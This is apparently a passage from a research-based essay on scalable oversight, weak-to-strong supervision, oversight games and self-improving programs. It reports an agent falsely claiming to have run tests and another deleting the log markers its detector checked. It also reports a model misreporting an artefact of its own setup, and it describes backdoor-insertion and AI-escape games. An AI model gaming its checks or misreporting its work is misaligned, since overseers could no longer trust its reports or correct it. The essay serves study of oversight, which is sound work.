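His definition takes the point of view of someone who is deciding whether to trust the overseer. Write O[X] for the overseer's estimate of some quantity X, S for the beliefs of the system, and E for what the person expects. The overseer's beliefs dominate the system's if

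E[X | Φ(O, S)] = E[O[X] | Φ(O, S)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a bridge will collapse at 1 percent and the system puts it at 40 percent. If the person learns both figures and still believes 1 percent, this fits the condition. If the system's figure makes the person more worried, the system seems to know something about the bridge that the overseer has missed. A universal overseer dominates every computation up to some limit on complexity, while using only slightly more computing power than the computation it oversees.

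The overseer doesn't need to be able to build the system or follow every step of its calculations. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A computer finds the best line much faster than a person could, but he thinks it probably has no information about the data that the person lacks.

The condition is much harder to meet when a search selected the program for predicting well. Such a program might simulate a room atom by atom, including two people in it. In a sense it then knows what those people believe, although nothing in its code refers to people or beliefs. To know as much, the overseer has to work out which patterns of atoms correspond to which thoughts.

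An overseer also can't rely on a system's good record, as Hardy came to rely on Ramanujan's, because the system may be building trust to exploit later. A universal overseer would have to know about such a plan, because the system would know about it.

The definition also has gaps. Christiano leaves open which ways of attributing beliefs to a program are reasonable, and he calls this the biggest source of informality. Universality also depends on whose expectations E represents. A debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Bob's point of view unless he thinks she knows everything he does. Even then, the condition only gives him a reason not to expect deception and doesn't prove that it won't happen. Christiano considered using debates or teams of people with AI assistants as overseers, but thought none of the practical versions was likely to be universal without some further mechanism.

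## What have experiments with weak evaluators and self-improving systems found?

Experiments don't need the idealized assumptions of debate theory, because they use real models that make mistakes and run out of time. In some experiments a weak AI model supervises a stronger one, and in others a program searches for a better version of itself. The results depend heavily on what scores the answers, which may be a weaker model, an equally capable one, or an external check such as a set of tests or the rules of a game.

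### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback. To study this, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a small language model:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions. Some of its labels will be wrong.
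2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. For comparison, train another copy of the large model on correct labels.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), where "accuracy" is the share of test questions a model gets right:

PGR = (accuracy after step 2 − small model's accuracy) / (accuracy after step 3 − small model's accuracy)

If the small model scores 60 percent, and the large model scores 90 percent when trained on correct labels and 75 percent when trained on the small model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is one half. A large model that copied the small model exactly, including its errors, would have a PGR of zero.

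When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that the large model can already do the task because of its earlier training, so the supervisor's labels only have to show which task it is. Adding a reward for confident answers to the training objective raised the recovery to nearly 80 percent. On chess puzzles, passing the labels up through a chain of intermediate models worked best.

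The results were much worse for reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which replies people will prefer. None of the methods closed most of the gap on this task, which is the one most like evaluating open-ended work.

The supervisor in these experiments was weaker than the model it trained, but the researchers had correct labels and could measure the performance gap recovered (PGR). The supervisor could not have measured this itself, because whenever the stronger model corrected one of its mistakes, the correct answer would differ from the supervisor's label. Scoring by agreement with those labels would favor a model that copied the supervisor's errors.

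A strong model's disagreement with its weak teacher can be a good sign. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that on tasks with numerical answers, under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But a strong model that has gone wrong also disagrees with its teacher, and the teacher can't easily tell the two cases apart. The paper also finds that the results are limited by the teacher's accuracy and by how well its confidence matches that accuracy. Too much training on the teacher's labels makes the strong model fit their errors.

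Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may be easier than the real problem in two ways. Their large models were trained on a great deal of human text, which already included human-level answers to questions like those in the experiments, but no one has written superhuman answers to train a future model on. A future model will also be very good at imitating people, so it may learn what its supervisors would say more easily than what is true.

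### Games against a stronger opponent

The large models in those experiments had no reason to deceive their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which one model, called Houdini, tries to get past another, called the Guard. They had many pairs of models play each other and gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

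p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once play is perfect. This pattern held for a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always moves to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose, so being more intelligent doesn't help a model that has found this rule.

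They applied the same method to four games meant to resemble oversight:

| Game | The Guard's task | What decides the result | Who benefits from greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find and vote out a secret killer | The rules | Both sides, Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after three rounds | An answer key | The judge | 51.7% |
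| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden flaw | Software tests and the Guard's verdict | Both sides, Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a role-played AI from escaping | A third model, which narrates the story | The Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks the best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. On another set of questions, greater ability helped neither the judge nor the debaters much.

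In Backdoor Code, the Houdini had to alter a program so that it still passed its usual tests but failed on one chosen input. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models. Even the strongest Houdinis barely won more than half their games against the weakest Guards. Engels and colleagues point out that real attacks can spread across many files and are harder to spot.

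The wargame results are the hardest to interpret, because there is no mechanical way to check whether an imaginary escape would have worked. The narrator also introduced the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, as the person the AI was trying to manipulate in 12 percent of the games.

The percentages in the table are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues measured single games between models available by early 2025, fitted lines to the ratings, and used them to estimate how well "nested" oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. The estimates use the number of steps that gives the best chance of success.

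A simple case shows when extra steps help. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that a Guard has an advantage of A points over a Houdini of equal general ability. If n equal steps cover a total gap of D points, the chance that all of them succeed is

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

When the gap is 500 points and the Guard's advantage at equal ability is 200, oversight succeeds 15 percent of the time with one step, 18 percent with two and 16 percent with three, so nesting hardly helps. When the gap is 1,500 and the advantage is 1,000, one step succeeds 5 percent of the time and eight steps succeed 93 percent of the time. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, a single step is best. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding tasks where checking is easier than cheating for equally able players.

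The calculation also assumes that each model can be trusted once its overseer has won, but identifying the killer in Mafia doesn't make the killer honest. The steps may not be independent either, since a flaw that one Guard misses could make the next Guard worse. Even if they are independent, small risks add up over many successors. If each step has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that none has failed drops below one half at the seventh step.

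### Are models better at judging answers than at producing them?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how well a model can pick out its own correct answers. The model wrote many answers to each question, scored them itself and kept those with high scores. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the answers it kept minus the accuracy of all its answers. On mathematics problems, the gap as a share of the room left for improvement grew with the computation used to train the model. On factual questions there was almost no gap, probably because a model that doesn't know a date can't recognize the correct one either.

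They also trained models repeatedly on the answers they had kept. The gap vanished within two or three rounds, and the answers became less varied. The evaluator was exactly as capable as the system it judged, and its judgments soon stopped improving that system.

Asking a model to review its own work can make the work worse. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 check and revise its answers to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 89 percent after two rounds. Newer models are much better at catching their own mistakes, largely because developers have trained them on problems with checkable answers.

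A group of weak judges can do better than one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) had a model with 70 billion parameters write many answers to difficult questions. Several judges, none larger than that model, scored the answers, and a statistical method weighted the judges by their estimated reliability. The selected answers were right 87.7 percent of the time, about the same accuracy as o3-mini, a much stronger model. The researchers then trained a judge with only 400 million parameters to imitate the group, and it kept nearly all of the accuracy. This judge was less than a hundredth of the generator's size, although it had learned to evaluate answers from larger models.

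Unlike most real work, all these questions have answer keys. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' tasks, with people grading the results. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff. These models did better on clearly defined tasks such as data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement.

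One of the failures was in evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. The data were accurate, but GPT-6 Astra failed to identify its own setup as the cause.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. None of the six tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, and no mechanical check could correct their judgments. A model with the same bias might reject a successor whose work was better than its own but different from it. However, Epoch compared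 models with people and didn't test how models judge their successors.

### Self-play from fixed rules

AlphaZero shows how far a system can improve when its evaluator is simple but never wrong. DeepMind gave it the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. AlphaZero improves it as follows:

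1. Before each move, use the network to explore several hundred possible continuations. This search usually finds a better move than the network would choose at a glance.
2. Play both sides of the game in this way until the rules determine the result.
3. Adjust the network so that its first guesses come closer to the moves the search chose and the results that followed.
4. Repeat with the adjusted network, which makes the next search stronger.

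The network is therefore trained to match the same network given more computation per move. The rules of the game lie outside this loop and keep a mistake shared by both versions from lasting forever, because a bad plan eventually loses games. In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialized processors. It then won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Nearly all of this strength came from computation, since the program and the rules took little code.

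AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, adopted a new network only if it won at least 55 percent of 400 games against the best one so far. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in 40, so the test was reasonably strict. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest network, so it improved without formally checking whether each new network was better.

Self-play tests a system only against opponents similar to itself, so it can miss weaknesses that other opponents exploit. KataGo, a Go program that also learned mainly through self-play, is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it. That opponent lost to human amateurs, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It did so by steering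 the game into positions that KataGo misjudged.

### Programs that rewrite programs

More recent systems use a language model to propose changes to a program and a test to decide which changes to keep. The Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first to do this to its own code. It starts with a short "improver", a program that asks a language model for better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new version by how well it improved solutions to other problems.

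The improver got better over several rounds with GPT-4, coming up with known search methods such as genetic algorithms, but it got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The language model never changed, so its ability probably limited how far the improver could go. The scores were calculated mechanically, outside the loop, but could still be exploited. One proposed solution took advantage of a mismatch in the shape of its output and received an "accuracy" of more than 1,000 percent.

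Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in 2025, applies a similar method to science and engineering. The user supplies a program to improve and a second program that scores each new version. Language models suggest edits, and the best versions become starting points for further edits. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. Anyone can check that the new method works by doing the algebra.

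AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, the family of language models it runs on, which reduced Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. This is an example of a system helping to build its successor, and timing the training was enough to verify the gain. But the speedup doesn't show whether the resulting model was better or safer, which is much harder to measure.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), rewrites its own code to get better at programming. It consists of a fixed language model and the code the model uses to read files, make edits and check its work. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, lets it modify its own code, tests the modified agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Because the archive keeps many agents, a good agent can descend from a mediocre one.

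After 80 rounds, the best agent could fix 50 percent of the real software bugs it was tested on, up from 20 percent. On a second set of tasks, in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Software tests decided the results, so the evaluator was separate from the system being improved.

Choosing the best agent by a noisy score explains only a small part of the first gain. The largest tests used 200 tasks, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If 80 agents had been equally good, the luckiest would have scored roughly 9 points above the average, but the gain was 30 points.

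The same project also used an evaluator that was easier to fool. Some agents falsely reported that they had run tests on their code. The researchers tried to train agents not to do this, using a score from a detector that checked their logs for special markers. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, so the detector no longer found anything wrong.

Wang and colleagues' *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) found that an agent's own test score was a weak guide to how well its descendants would do. Their system instead rates an agent by the results of all its descendants so far. This is better evidence, but it requires building and testing several generations first.

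An AI system can fail to make much progress even when it can measure its results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents tried to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The agents could run their own experiments, with thousands of dollars of computing time. Their best efforts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains. Since the agents could measure whether an idea worked, they seem to have been held back more by a lack of good ideas than by the lack of a good evaluator. According to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise", so someone would still have to check the agents' accounts of their progress.

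### Models that learn only from themselves

In January 2026 the computer scientist Hector Zenil argued that self-improvement without an outside signal must end in decline. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, considers a series of models, each trained partly on real data and partly on text that the previous model wrote. If P is the distribution of real data, Q_t is the distribution of what model t writes, and α_t is the share of outside signal, then the next model learns from

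P′_t = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Each model learns by matching, as closely as it can, a finite sample from a mixture of real data and the previous model's output. Zenil proves that if the share of real data is zero, the models' output becomes less and less varied, because rare events are missing from the sample and the next model never learns about them. Zenil also proves that if the share shrinks towards zero, random errors accumulate, because there is less and less real data to correct them.

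A model of a fair coin illustrates the first result. Suppose each model is fitted to 100 flips generated by the previous one, with its probability of heads set to the share of heads in those flips. If 53 flips are heads, the model will produce heads 53 percent of the time. The next sample may contain 49 heads or 58, and eventually one will be all heads or all tails. Every later model will then produce only that side. Reaching that point takes about 140 generations on average, according to a standard formula from population genetics, where the same process is called genetic drift.

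With a million flips per generation, it would take about 1.4 million generations. Zenil's theorem gives the direction of change but no useful estimate of its speed, so it can't show that a few generations of successors trained on large samples would decline noticeably.

Models also don't always collapse when the share of real data shrinks. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the old data, real and artificial, and added new artificial data in every round, so the share of real data fell towards zero. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error still never exceeds about 1.64 times its initial value. Zenil's models decline partly because each one learns only from the latest model and new data, and discards everything earlier.

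Zenil acknowledges that the argument is conditional. If the outside share stays above some fixed level, the models approach the real distribution in the ideal case. Zenil applies the argument to the usual picture of an intelligence explosion because that picture involves systems that need less and less outside input. But a system could work without people and still receive outside signal, which Zenil defines to include feedback from the environment and answers checked by an external verifier. A laboratory run entirely by robots would get such a signal from every experiment.

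Zenil also concludes that intelligence can't grow in a closed loop, because training on a model's own output can't add information about the real data. But as with Mahoney's log n theorem, this limit on information doesn't prevent the system's ability from growing.

None of the self-improving systems above meets Zenil's assumptions. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules of the game determined who won. The Self-Taught Optimizer, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on outside tests and didn't train their language models on their own output. The models in the weak-to-strong experiments learned from another model's labels, but the questions were real and the training lasted only a few steps.

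Zenil accepts that AlphaZero is an exception and attributes this to its perfect verifier, which open-ended tasks lack. Zenil argues that a fixed but imperfect test will encourage the system to exploit it, as the agent that removed the markers did. This is a serious problem, but it differs from the collapse that the theorems describe. An imperfect signal from outside can still be useful. For example, doctors learn which drugs work from patients' recoveries, though recovery is a noisy measure.

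Language models can also learn a lot from their own attempts when a program checks the answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that practised on mathematics and programming problems and got a reward whenever its final answer was correct. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek did not use another neural network as the judge, because the model might have learned to exploit it.

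The closest real system to a closed loop is probably the one in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues at Meta. A model wrote several replies to each request, graded them itself and trained on its own preferences, with no mechanical check available. Over three versions, the share of comparisons it won against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10 to 20 percent, so there was no sign of collapse. But another language model judged those comparisons, and the replies had more than doubled in length. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain was real.
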